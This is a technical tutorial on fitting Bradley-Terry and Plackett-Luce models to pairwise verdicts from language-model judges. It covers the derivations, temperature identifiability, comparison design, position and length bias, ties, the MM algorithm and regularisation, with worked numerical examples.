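# Fitting choice models to the pairwise verdicts of language-model judges

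## Judges' verdicts and the Plackett-Luce model

A language-model judge is a language model that an evaluator prompts to compare or grade the outputs of AI systems. In the pairwise version, the judge gets a user's request and two responses, and picks the better, safer or more harmful one, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. Researchers use such judges mainly for open-ended output, which has no answer key. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, note that human comparisons are expensive, slow and hard to reproduce. They add that a judge gives steadier answers when it compares two responses than when it grades one alone.

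A few thousand verdicts are hard to read, so evaluators fit a statistical choice model that gives each item one number, its score. For pairs, they usually use the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, unaware that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked it out for chess in the 1920s. The Plackett-Luce model extends it to choices among any number of items. In both models, a temperature parameter describes how strongly the judge reacts to differences in score.

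### What a verdict looks like

In *BayesJudge* (2026), which models human and machine judgments together, the judge answers with a single letter: A for the first response, B for the second, or C for a tie. It judges each pair twice, once in each order. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also lets the judge declare no preference, because two solutions may both be right or both be wrong, and forcing a choice would then add noise. Some evaluators record the probability that the judge model assigns to each answer instead of the letter. This keeps more information if the probabilities are consistent with one another, but often they aren't.

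An item is whatever receives a score, and can be a single response or a whole model. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) score single responses in *Who can we trust?*. One of their datasets has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries of each, which makes 120 possible pairs per article. On a leaderboard, the items are the language models, and each verdict compares two models' responses to the same prompt.

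### Why win counts fall short

Suppose one model wins 60 of 100 comparisons against strong opponents and another wins 70 of 100 against weak ones. The second model has more wins, but it isn't necessarily better, because its opponents were weaker. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark, reports both a win rate and a Bradley-Terry score. The two rankings can differ slightly because a win over a strong opponent counts for more in the Bradley-Terry score.

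Fitting a Bradley-Terry model has a smaller advantage over counting wins when the schedule is balanced. If every item meets every other equally often, wins and Bradley-Terry scores rank the items in the same order. Given the schedule, the fitted scores depend only on each item's total number of wins. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) also presents the converse, that under mild conditions a model in which those totals carry all the information about strength has to be Bradley-Terry.

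Scores can predict the verdict on a pair that the judge never saw, which a list of wins cannot do. For 16 summaries, the model reproduces all 120 pairwise probabilities from 15 score differences. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) stress in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that the preferences must fit on a single scale. If a judge tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce its probabilities.

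### From Luce's axiom to the formulas

The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that choice probabilities obey a single restriction. Let A be the full set of items and S any smaller set drawn from it. Write p_A(i) for the probability that the judge picks item i when all of A is on offer, and p_S(i) for the probability when only S is. Luce's choice axiom requires, for every item i in every S,

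p_S(i) = p_A(i) / Σ_{k in S} p_A(k)

Removing some items from the menu redistributes their probability among the remaining items in proportion to what those already had, so the odds between any two remaining items do not change.

The Plackett-Luce formula follows almost at once. Give each item a weight w_i, equal to p_A(i) times any positive constant. The constant cancels between top and bottom, which leaves

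p_S(i) = w_i / Σ_{k in S} w_k

If no choice probability is exactly 0 or 1, every weight is positive and has a logarithm. Pick a positive number T, define the score as s_i = T log w_i, and the weight becomes exp(s_i/T):

P(i from S) = exp(s_i/T) / Σ_{j in S} exp(s_j/T)

Multiplying all the weights by a constant adds the same amount to every score, so only differences between scores have meaning. The axiom gives only the weights. We introduced T when we defined scores from the weights, and we could have chosen any positive value for it.

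A judge may also rank a whole list. The model treats a ranking as a run of choices: the best of all the items, then the best of those left, and so on down. For n items ranked in the order 1, 2, …, n,

P(ranking) = Π_{k=1..n−1} [ exp(s_k/T) / Σ_{m=k..n} exp(s_m/T) ]

With two items there is only one choice to make, and dividing top and bottom by exp(s_i/T) gives the Bradley-Terry form

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)/T)) = σ((s_i − s_j)/T)

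where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the logistic function. The log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), then equal (s_i − s_j)/T. Plotted against the score difference they form a straight line through zero, and its slope, 1/T, is the judge's sensitivity.

The same expression gives the probability that i comes anywhere ahead of j in a full ranking, as *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves in a lemma. However, pairs from one ranking are not independent verdicts, so their probabilities cannot simply be multiplied. With three equal items, for example, each has a one-in-three chance of coming first, but multiplying its two pairwise probabilities gives one in four.

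For pairwise data, the axiom requires that odds multiply. If the judge prefers A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, it must prefer A to C at 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86. This is a strong claim about a judge, and verdicts can contradict it.

The standard objection to the axiom is about near-duplicates. A commuter who is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus does each half the time. Add a blue bus that is otherwise identical, and the axiom implies that each option is chosen a third of the time, though most people would expect the commuter to keep driving half the time. This problem never shows up in pairwise verdicts, because the car, red bus and blue bus all tie with one another and equal scores fit perfectly. The error appears when someone uses those scores to predict a choice among all three. Language models can break the axiom in other ways too. Buchanan and Foster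 (2026) found in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that adding a plainly inferior third investment to a menu can change how strongly a model prefers one of the original two.

### The same formula from noisy impressions

A second route to Plackett-Luce starts from an older idea. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone supposed in 1927 that an object makes a slightly different impression on each occasion, and that a person picks whichever impression is strongest at the time. Economists know this as a random-utility model. For a judge it reads

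u_i = s_i + T g_i

where the judge picks the item with the largest u_i, and the g_i are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which P(g ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x)). This is a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. T is the scale of the noise, whose standard deviation comes to about 1.28 T.

Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, gives a short proof of a result that he credits to Holman and Marley. Turn each utility into exp(−u_i/T), which equals exp(−g_i)/w_i. When g_i is Gumbel, exp(−g_i) behaves like a random waiting time with rate 1, so dividing it by w_i gives a waiting time with rate w_i. The largest utility has become the shortest wait. Picture one alarm clock per item. The probability that clock i rings first is

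∫ w_i exp(−w_i t) × Π_{j≠i} exp(−w_j t) dt = w_i / Σ_j w_j, with t running from 0 to infinity

The first factor is the density for clock i ringing at time t, and the product is the probability that no other clock has rung by then. The right-hand side is again the Plackett-Luce formula.

Yellott gave a reason to use Gumbel noise instead of the normal noise that Thurstone used. Suppose someone is offered coffee, tea and milk, with the same number of identical servings of each. If the chance of choosing coffee must not depend on that number, then the noise in Thurstone's framework has to be Gumbel.

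For pairs, the choice of noise distribution hardly matters. Normal noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which Hamilton and colleagues report usually fits very similarly to Bradley-Terry. Yellott showed that other noise distributions reproduce the Bradley-Terry probabilities exactly for pairs, and that the Gumbel becomes unique only with choices among three. A good Bradley-Terry fit to pairwise verdicts is therefore no evidence that a judge's internal noise follows a Gumbel distribution. It makes more sense to read the noise term as standing for everything besides the scores that affects the verdicts. When the items are whole models, that includes which prompts they happened to be given.

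### A worked example

If three responses, A, B and C, have scores 1, 0.5 and 0, their weights at T = 1 are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 5.37. Dividing each weight by the sum gives the probability that the judge picks that response as the best of the three, which is about 0.51 for A, 0.31 for B and 0.19 for C. The full ranking A, B, C has probability 0.51 × 0.62, or about 0.32, where 0.62 is the probability that the judge picks B over C once A has been picked. The table shows the effect of changing T while the scores stay fixed.

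| T | A best of three | B best of three | C best of three | A over C as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The order of the responses is the same in every row. As T falls towards zero, the probability that the judge picks A in a pairwise comparison approaches 1, and as T grows, it approaches 1/2.

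Leaderboards often report such scores on the Elo scale from chess. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) gives the usual conversion, 1500 plus 400/ln 10 times the score, with T set to 1. The 1500 is arbitrary. The gap of 1 between A and C becomes 174 Elo points.

### Why one judge cannot reveal its temperature

Suppose a judge prefers A to C in 73 of 100 comparisons. Scores of 1 for A and 0 for C fit this well at T = 1, but so do scores of 2 and 0 at T = 2, or 10 and 0 at T = 10. The formulas use scores and temperature only through the ratio (s_i − s_j)/T, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves every probability unchanged. Collecting a million more verdicts from the same judge, or asking it for full rankings, would not determine T separately from the scale of the scores.

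Statisticians call a parameter identified if enough data could determine it. For one judge, T on its own is not identified. Evaluators normally set it to 1, which puts the scores in units of that judge's noise. A wide spread of fitted scores can then come from responses that differ a lot or from a judge that reacts sharply to small differences, and the fit cannot show which. In *Derivation of the logit model*, a teaching note on choice models, Bierlaire cautions that the scale exists even though it is not identified, and that this matters when someone applies the fitted model in a specific context.

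T becomes meaningful once something else constrains the scores. An evaluator might take the scores from an outside source, such as human comparisons, and measure how steeply the judge's log-odds rise with them. Or the evaluator might have two judges compare the same items and fit one set of scores to both. If the first judge prefers A to C with probability 0.88 and the second with probability 0.62, their log-odds are about 2 and 0.5, so the second judge's temperature is about four times the first's, whatever the gap between the two items' scores. The same method can compare one judge under two conditions, such as two wordings of its instructions.

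Sharing scores across judges fixes only the ratios between their temperatures. Xu and colleagues, who give each judge a sensitivity that multiplies the score differences, prove that multiplying all the scores and dividing all the sensitivities by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged. They fix the scale by convention, requiring the logarithms of the sensitivities to sum to zero. They also need at least two items whose scores differ, because a judge of any sensitivity is equally likely to choose either of two items with the same score.

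A judge can also have high sensitivity but poor judgment. Sensitivity measures how decisively a judge follows the fitted scores, which are estimated from the judges' own verdicts. If most of a panel favors confident wrong answers, the judge that favors them most strongly can have the highest sensitivity.

### Decoding temperature is something else

The judge model also has its own temperature setting, the decoding temperature τ. To produce the next token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a number called a logit for each candidate. The software divides the logits by τ and turns the results into probabilities with the same exponential formula as Plackett-Luce. Buchanan and Foster show that this is exactly equivalent to a random-utility model with Gumbel noise of scale τ, so the shared name "temperature" reflects shared mathematics. However, τ applies to tokens such as "A"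 and "B" and is chosen by the operator, while T belongs to a model of the responses that those letters stand for, and an evaluator can only infer it.

The two temperatures are directly related in one special case. If the judge answers with a single token and writes no reasoning first, its log-odds for "A" over "B" are the logit gap divided by τ, so halving τ doubles them. If the logit gap also equals c times the score difference, then T = τ/c. This relation does not carry over to a judge that reasons in writing before it answers, because τ then also acts on every token of the reasoning.

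The choice model remains probabilistic when τ is zero. The judge should then repeat its verdict when given the same prompt, but one model's responses will still beat another's on some prompts and lose on others, and the fitted probabilities have to reflect that variation.

### Two influences the formulas leave out

These formulas don't account for a response's position in the prompt or its length, and judges react to both. Position bias is a judge's preference for the response in the first slot, or the second, whatever its content. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, on average favoured the first slot on every criterion, including safety. Length bias is a judge's preference for longer or more elaborate responses beyond what their quality warrants. An evaluator can detect position bias by running every comparison in both orders and looking for verdicts that change with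 the order. A response's length is the same in both orders, so this check misses length bias, which directly affects the response's score.

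## Collecting the verdicts

An evaluator cannot undo some decisions about collecting verdicts once the judge has run. If they saved only the letter of each verdict, they cannot recover the judge's probabilities. If the judge never compared an item in one group with an item in another, no choice model can put the two groups on one scale.

### Comparisons or absolute grades

A judge can grade each response separately, say from 1 to 10, instead of comparing responses. Grading N responses takes N queries, while comparing every pair in both orders takes N(N − 1). For 30 responses, that is 30 queries instead of 870. Grades also place responses on an absolute scale, which comparisons do not. If two responses both contain dangerous instructions, a judge comparing them will still pick one as the safer, and the scores fitted to its comparisons will look the same as if both were acceptable.

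The main argument for comparisons is that judges use grading scales inconsistently. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, had several models assess how strongly short texts support or oppose values such as benevolence. When the models rated the same text directly, from −10 to 10, their ratings had an average variance of 12.6, compared with 2.1 for scores fitted to their rankings of the texts. The fitted scores also put pairs of texts in the same order as human labels 84.2% of the time, against 77.4% for direct ratings. The fitting procedure rescales all scores to a common range, which can reduce the variance by itself. But rescaling cannot change the order of the texts, so it doesn't explain the better agreement with human labels. Pooling many comparisons per text may explain part of it.

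Single grades are also coarse. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, had GPT-5.4 grade four responses to each request in RewardBench 2, a benchmark where one of the four is correct. Ties, which count as errors, occurred in 20.4% of examples. Averaging eight grades per response cut ties to 4.5% and raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.5%, at five times the cost. Most of the gain came from the first three grades.

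Pairwise comparisons seem more vulnerable to superficial features than absolute grades are. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) gave weaker responses distractor features that judges like, which flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences but only 9% of absolute grades. Jeong, Park and colleagues, in *The Comparative Trap*, likewise found that comparing two outputs strengthens a judge's preference for verbosity and an authoritative tone. The risk is greatest when developers trained the evaluated model on a judge's verdicts, because it may have learned to produce such features. Human annotators can behave differently. In *Peering Through Preferences*, they graded denser responses higher but favored accuracy when comparing. In the same study, models trained on rankings beat models trained on ratings when evaluated by comparison, but not when evaluated by grades.

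*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested both formats on pairs of conversations in which one has a single planted flaw, and ranked 21 judges by how well they found it. On a sample of 100 pairs, the ranking from comparisons and the ranking from grades had a Spearman correlation of 0.809, where 1 would mean identical orders. The Kendall correlation was 0.660, so the two formats ordered about one in six pairs of judges differently. These are rankings of judges, so they give only indirect evidence about how much the format would reorder the items being judged. Grading worked much better with strong judges. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the unflawed conversation more than 4 points above the flawed one, while the gap for the three weakest judges was under 1 point.

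Comparisons are usually better for ranking responses of similar quality, as long as the evaluator tests for superficial features. Grades suit questions about a threshold, such as whether a response is harmful at all. An evaluator can also combine the two. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, added one grade per summary to a full set of comparisons. This took little extra computation and raised the average correlation with human ratings slightly, from 0.423 to 0.432.

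### Pairs or longer lists

The Plackett-Luce model also accepts rankings of longer lists. One query that ranks six items gives an order for all 15 pairs, but how much this helps depends on how accurately the judge ranks longer lists. Kim and colleagues tried both pairwise comparisons and longer rankings at two stages of their work and reached different conclusions.

For each value, 10,000 texts first had to be scored from scratch. One test compared using 15 pairs per text with using six ranked lists of five, so the number of rankings times the list length was 30 in both cases. The pairs matched human labels better, even though the lists implied four times as many pairwise orderings. Accuracy leveled off at about 30 pairs per text.

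Later they used these texts as anchors for scoring new responses. The judge ranked each new response together with five anchors, and the fit held the anchors' scores fixed and estimated only the new one. Lists of six converged faster than pairs for the same number of comparisons. After three rankings, the score was within 1 point of a nearly converged reference on the 20-point scale. However, this test measured how soon an estimate stops moving, and estimates from a consistently biased judge would settle just as quickly on a wrong value.

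Lists also make order effects harder to control. An evaluator can run both orders of a pair, but a list of six items has 720. Pairs are therefore the safer default, while lists are useful for placing new items among well-measured ones when queries are expensive.

### Forced choice or ties

A judge forced to choose between two items it can't tell apart may pick by position or length. Allowing ties keeps out some of that noise, but it can also hide slight preferences. A judge that would pick A 55 times in 100 under forced choice might call a tie every time. Judges may also differ in how readily they call ties, so the tie rate depends on the judge as well as on the items, and the fitted model has to account for that.

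In safety evaluations, a single tie option combines cases where both responses are harmless with cases where both are harmful. Two separate tie answers distinguish these cases with almost no extra effort. Ties make most sense when responses can be equivalent, such as two plain refusals. When responses differ but the comparison is close, forced choice with repeated verdicts or token probabilities gives more information.

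### Repeated verdicts and token probabilities

A judge may change its verdict when it sees the same pair again. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's most common one, averaged 13.6%. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of pairs had a flip rate above 20%. At a flip rate of 14%, two verdicts on the same pair disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

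The experiment was a hard test, because Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality. He also randomized their order between repeats, so position bias accounts for some of the flips. Both judges are old, and current ones may be more consistent. Setting the decoding temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but didn't eliminate it. Rewording the instructions while keeping their meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. Repeating a prompt cannot average out an effect of its wording.

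Yagubyan estimates that the majority of 11 verdicts matches the majority of all 50 with 95% probability on average, and that high-variance pairs need 15 verdicts. The 11 verdicts came from the same 50, so the agreement looks better than it would with fresh verdicts. An evaluator fitting a choice model should keep the win counts, not just the majority, because 6 wins out of 11 and 11 wins out of 11 give the same majority but imply very different score gaps.

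When the items are whole models, new prompts are usually worth more than repeats. Suppose the judge compares two models on n prompts, r times each. The variance of the observed win rate is then

σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nr)

where σ_b² is the variance of the win probability between prompts and σ_w² is the average variance of a single verdict on a given prompt. If the budget fixes the total number of verdicts, nr, adding prompts shrinks σ_b²/n and leaves the rest unchanged. One verdict on each of 500 prompts is therefore better than five on each of 100, unless new responses are expensive to generate. Repeating a small subset is still worthwhile, because it shows how noisy the judge is.

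If the judge answers with a single letter and no reasoning, one query can replace all the repeats. The evaluator reads the token probabilities for A and B and rescales them to sum to one. The rescaled probability of A is the share of A verdicts that repeated queries would converge to at a decoding temperature of 1. Estimating that share from 50 repeats would leave a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. This method works only if the provider exposes token probabilities.

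Fathullah and Gales put these probabilities into a "soft" Bradley-Terry model, which counts a probability of 0.7 as 0.7 of a win and 0.3 of a loss. They found that the probabilities were overconfident and that rescaling them with a single temperature was not enough to correct this. A probability of 0.95 for A shows that the judge strongly favours A, but A may be better much less than 95% of the time.

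With grades, too, one can use the full distribution or only its most likely value. Suppose a judge gives one response an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4, and gives another an 8 with probability 0.9 and a 9 with probability 0.1. The most likely grade (the mode) is 8 for both, but the means are 8.4 and 8.1, so only the mean distinguishes the two responses. Lail and Markham estimate this mean by averaging eight sampled grades.

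### Reasoning before the verdict

Many judges now reason in writing before they answer, which changes what the token probabilities mean. Once the written reasoning favors A, the probability of the letter A is usually near 1, even when the decision was close. Most of the uncertainty is in which argument the judge writes. To measure it, the evaluator has to sample several complete answers and count the verdicts.

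Longer reasoning does not reliably produce better verdicts. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the top-ranked judge averaged 1,723 tokens per comparison, while many mid-ranked judges averaged 7,000 to 10,000. Too little reasoning can also be a problem. Claude Opus 4.7, which adjusts its own reasoning length, averaged only 549 tokens and ranked 11th of 21. Tang and colleagues tried four revised prompts on it, including one with an instruction to reason step by step, but none made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. They advise evaluators to switch judges instead of tuning prompts.

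An evaluator can test whether reasoning helps a particular judge by running a pilot with and without it on a few hundred pairs with trusted answers. The setting should then stay fixed, since changing it halfway amounts to adding a second judge. Asking the judge for reasons that someone can check also helps. Tang and colleagues gave a judge credit only if it identified the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, which rules out most lucky guesses.

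### Which pairs to compare, and how many

A full design quickly becomes too expensive. It would take 1,114,080 queries for the 1,056 stories Fathullah and Gales used, and 435,000 to compare 30 models on 500 prompts. Evaluators therefore usually run only some of the possible comparisons, which must link all the items.

The comparisons form a graph in which each item is a point and a line joins any two items the judge has compared. If the graph falls into two separate parts, adding 5 to every score in one part doesn't change the predicted probability for any compared pair, because each depends on a difference within a single part. More verdicts within the parts therefore can't show which part is better. Comparisons between the parts solve this problem, but if the items in one part win all of them, the best-fitting gap between the parts is infinite.

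A disconnected graph can go unnoticed when the model is fitted with a prior that pulls every score towards zero, such as the one Fathullah and Gales use. The fit still returns a complete ranking, but the gap between the disconnected parts comes entirely from the prior. Tang and colleagues' code checks for disconnected parts and warns the user, which is a sensible precaution in any evaluation.

Thirty items need at least 29 compared pairs, but a design with so few can be very imprecise. Take 30 items of about equal strength, a budget of 2,900 independent verdicts and three ways to spend it:

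| Design | Verdicts per compared pair | Standard error of a score difference, at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, each item against the next | 100 | 1.08 between the two ends |
| Every item against one reference | 100 | 0.28 between any two others |
| All 435 pairs | about 6.7 | 0.20 between any two items |

In the chain, the errors of all 29 links add up. A single reference item works fairly well here only because it is about as strong as the others. The information a verdict gives about the score difference is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins. A comparison that one side wins 95% of the time gives about a fifth as much information as an even one, so a reference that nearly always loses would waste most of the budget.

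The same quantity gives a rough guide to sample size. With n independent verdicts on one pair, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). The log-odds are two standard errors from zero after about 400 verdicts if the judge prefers one item 55% of the time, and after about 20 if it prefers that item 73% of the time.

Choosing pairs at random is simple and often works well. When Tang and colleagues refitted their ranking of judges on a random 10% of the results, the new ranking's Spearman correlation with the full one was still above 0.95, though in biomedicine alone it was only 0.786. Their judges spanned almost 1,200 Elo points, and judges with closer ratings would need more data to rank.

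An evaluator can do better by choosing each comparison in light of the earlier ones. Fathullah and Gales fit the model to the verdicts so far, estimate how uncertain the scores are, and then query the pair whose order is most likely to be wrong. If μ_i is the current score of item i and Σ is the estimated covariance matrix of the scores, this is the pair with the largest

(Σ_ii − 2Σ_ij + Σ_jj) / (μ_i − μ_j)²

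The numerator is the variance of the score difference, and the denominator favors pairs with similar scores. The rule was tested on 100 articles with 16 summaries each, so a full design took 240 comparisons per article. The goal was to reach 90% of the full design's correlation with human ratings, which was modest because that correlation averaged only about 0.42. With Flan-T5, a small older model, as the judge, the rule needed about 28 comparisons for coherence and 19 for fluency. An earlier rule, designed to reduce overall uncertainty, needed 83 and 30.

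Adaptive selection can also do worse than random choice. When Fathullah and Gales chose comparisons on the 1,056 stories in batches of 100 or 400, the earlier rule had this problem because its batches lacked variety. The reordering rule was much more robust. Any such rule oversamples close pairs, so the evaluator should also set aside some randomly chosen pairs to test the fitted model.

### What to record

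Later analyses need more than the winner of each comparison. The evaluator should store the following for every query:

| Field | What to store | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The user's request and the exact instructions to the judge | Separating effects of wording from differences between items |
| Items | The full text of both responses and the models that wrote them | Fitting scores and rechecking verdicts |
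| Order shown | Which response came first | Estimating position bias |
| Lengths | The number of tokens in each response | Estimating length bias |
| Judge version | The exact model version, decoding temperature and reasoning setting | Detecting changes in the judge |
| Verdict | The raw answer, the parsed verdict and any token probabilities | Fitting scores and finding parsing errors |

Failed queries belong in the record too. Lail and Markham retried queries whose answers did not end in a valid grade, and a provider's content filter blocked some of their queries. In a safety evaluation, filters are most likely to block the most harmful responses, so dropping blocked queries without recording them can make a dangerous model look safer than it is.

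## Fitting scores and temperatures

Fitting a Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded verdicts most probable, a method known as maximum likelihood. Let c_ij be the number of times the judge chose item i over item j, and let n_ij = c_ij + c_ji be the number of times it compared the two. With T set to 1 as before, the logarithm of the probability of all the verdicts, the log-likelihood, is

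ℓ(s) = Σ_{i<j} [ c_ij log σ(s_i − s_j) + c_ji log σ(s_j − s_i) ]

Setting its derivative with respect to s_i to zero gives one equation per item:

Σ_j c_ij = Σ_j n_ij σ(s_i − s_j)

The left side is the number of comparisons item i won, and the right side is the number of wins the scores predict. At the best fit, the two are equal for every item.

Fang and colleagues point out that this is a logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. Each verdict becomes a row with +1 in one item's column, −1 in the other's and 0 elsewhere. The outcome is 1 if the item marked +1 won, and the regression coefficients are the scores. The regression has no intercept, because a constant would favor whichever item is marked +1. Every row sums to zero, so the evaluator also has to fix one score at 0 or make all the scores sum to 0.

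Using general-purpose software for this takes some care. For example, logistic regression in scikit-learn, a popular Python library, adds an intercept and a penalty on large coefficients unless the user turns them off.

### A worked fit

Suppose a judge gives 20 verdicts on each pair of items from A, B and C. A beats B 14 times, B beats C 13 times and A beats C 17 times, so A has 31 wins, B has 19 and C has 10.

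| Pair | Wins for the first item | Observed share | Fitted gap | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 14 of 20 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| B and C | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| A and C | 17 of 20 | 0.85 | 1.61 | 0.83 |

The model fits three observed shares with only two score gaps, so the fit is a compromise. The log-odds for A over B and for B over C add up to 1.47, while the direct comparison of A with C gives 1.73. The fitted gap between A and C is 1.61, which lies between these values. Each fitted probability differs from the observed share by about a third of a win in 20, far less than chance alone would produce.

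### The MM algorithm

Zermelo also described a way to solve these equations, which statisticians now call the MM algorithm. It works with the weights w_i = exp(s_i):

1. Set every weight to 1.
2. For each item i, add up n_ij/(w_i + w_j) over all its opponents j.
3. Divide the item's total number of wins by that sum to get its new weight.
4. Rescale the weights so that their product is 1, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.
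5. Take logarithms to get the scores.

In the example, the two gaps are 0.49 and 0.64 after the first round, 0.69 and 0.72 after the second, and 0.80 and 0.71 after the third. After ten rounds, both are within 0.002 of their final values.

MM stands for "minorize, maximize". *Accelerated MM Algorithms for Ranking Scores Inference from Comparison Data* (2019) describes the general idea, which is to maximize a simpler function that never rises above the real one. In terms of the weights, with c_i for the total wins of item i, the log-likelihood is

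Σ_i c_i log w_i − Σ_{i<j} n_ij log(w_i + w_j)

The second sum is the difficult part because each log(w_i + w_j) combines two weights. The algorithm replaces each of these logarithms with its tangent line at the current weights. A tangent to a logarithm never falls below the curve, so the new function never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the two are equal at the current weights. The new function also has a separate piece for each item, and step 3 maximizes each piece. A round therefore cannot lower the log-likelihood. *Efficient Bayesian Inference for Generalized Bradley-Terry Models* (2010) derives the same updates from expectation-maximization, a general method for models with unobserved variables.

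If a finite solution exists, the algorithm reaches it from any starting point, though *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) notes that it can be slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the equations into a faster update:

w_i ← [ Σ_j c_ij w_j/(w_i + w_j) ] / [ Σ_j c_ji/(w_i + w_j) ]

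If the evaluator updates one weight at a time, three rounds are enough to get 0.92 and 0.69 in the example. On simulated data with 1,000 items and 50,000 comparisons, Newman's update needed 12 rounds on average, while the classic update needed 1,270. For a leaderboard of 30 models, both finish almost at once.

The MM algorithm also fits the Plackett-Luce model to ranked lists. The win count in step 3 becomes the number of lists in which the item did not come last. The sum in step 2 has one term for each stage at which the item was still available, equal to one divided by the total weight of the items available at that stage.

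### Ties

The simplest treatment counts a tie as half a win for each item and leaves the algorithm unchanged. Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead gives ties a probability of their own. In Newman's notation,

P(i wins) = w_i / D and P(tie) = 2ν√(w_i w_j) / D, where D = w_i + w_j + 2ν√(w_i w_j)

The extra parameter ν is the odds of a tie between equally good items, and the fit estimates it along with the scores. If ν is 0.5, equally good items tie a third of the time. With the same ν and a score gap of 2, the better item wins 67% of the time, ties 24% and loses 9%.

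Counting ties as half-wins shrinks the gaps between scores. In the last case, the better item averages 0.79 wins per comparison, so the Bradley-Terry model estimates a gap of 1.31 instead of 2. For items of nearly equal quality, half-wins divide the gap by 1 + ν. When an evaluator compares judges, a judge that often declares ties will therefore seem less sensitive than one that rarely does, even if their decisive verdicts follow the same curve.

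The treatment of ties has less effect on rankings. Xu and colleagues fitted their model with ties counted as half-wins, then refitted it without the tied comparisons. The rankings stayed the same on three public datasets, and on a fourth, with 45 models, only two pairs swapped places.

In *OSCAR*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared half-wins with Davidson's model on the same four datasets by their log loss on held-out verdicts. Davidson's model had a lower loss on all four, by 0.0003 to 0.0083, but giving each judge its own sensitivity reduced the loss more on every dataset. Half-wins are therefore good enough for most rankings, while Davidson's model suits evaluations where tie rates differ between judges or are themselves of interest.

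### Probabilities instead of votes

In the soft Bradley-Terry model, which *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) introduced, a comparison in which the judge gives i a probability p of being better than j contributes

p log σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − p) log σ(s_j − s_i)

The algorithms for whole votes work here too. The "hard" version rounds each probability to a vote first.

If a judge's probabilities fit a single scale exactly, both versions give the same ranking. Overconfidence alone doesn't change the ranking. If the judge's log-odds are all twice what they should be, the soft scores double but stay in the same order. Problems start when the probabilities are inconsistent with one another, because fitting the soft version also means reconciling their sizes.

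Qian and colleagues found that the hard version, which uses votes, often worked better for a single judge. On the news summaries described earlier, it agreed better with human scores for six of eight small judges, by at most 0.03 in Spearman correlation. On a dialogue dataset, the advantage reached 0.08 for one judge. Judges with more cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) generally gained more from the hard version. When they pooled all eight judges, the soft version did better on both datasets, probably because some of the judges' inconsistencies canceled out.

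### When scores run to infinity

If A beats B in all 20 comparisons, the log-likelihood is 20 log σ(s_A − s_B), which keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Statisticians call this separation. Fang and colleagues give the exact condition for avoiding it, which Lester Ford proved in 1957. For every way of dividing the items into two groups, at least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other. The data violate this condition if any item wins or loses every comparison.

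Software may not warn the user when an item never loses. The MM algorithm increases that item's weight a little in every iteration, so its reported score depends on when the program stops. Newman's update returns infinity in the first iteration, which at least makes the problem obvious.

Estimates are also unstable near separation. A record of 19 wins in 20 gives a score gap of 2.94, while 20 wins in 20 gives an infinite gap. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) cites this instability as a reason to use priors.

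A ridge penalty subtracts (λ/2) Σ_i s_i² from the log-likelihood, which discourages extreme scores and guarantees a finite answer. It has the same effect as a normal prior on the scores with mean zero and variance 1/λ. Newman prefers a logistic prior, which amounts to giving each item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. The table shows the fitted gap in two cases.

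| Method | A beats B 20 times in 20 | A and B in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | infinite | 0.92 |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 6.43 | 0.92 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 2.65 | 0.84 |

The penalty shrinks the gap between the two items' scores somewhat when verdicts are mixed, but it determines the size of the gap when they are unanimous. The gap of 3.34 under the logistic prior in the unanimous case depends just as much on the prior. An evaluator who reports such a gap should state the penalty and show how the gap changes under another one. The choice of penalty does not affect the order of the two items.

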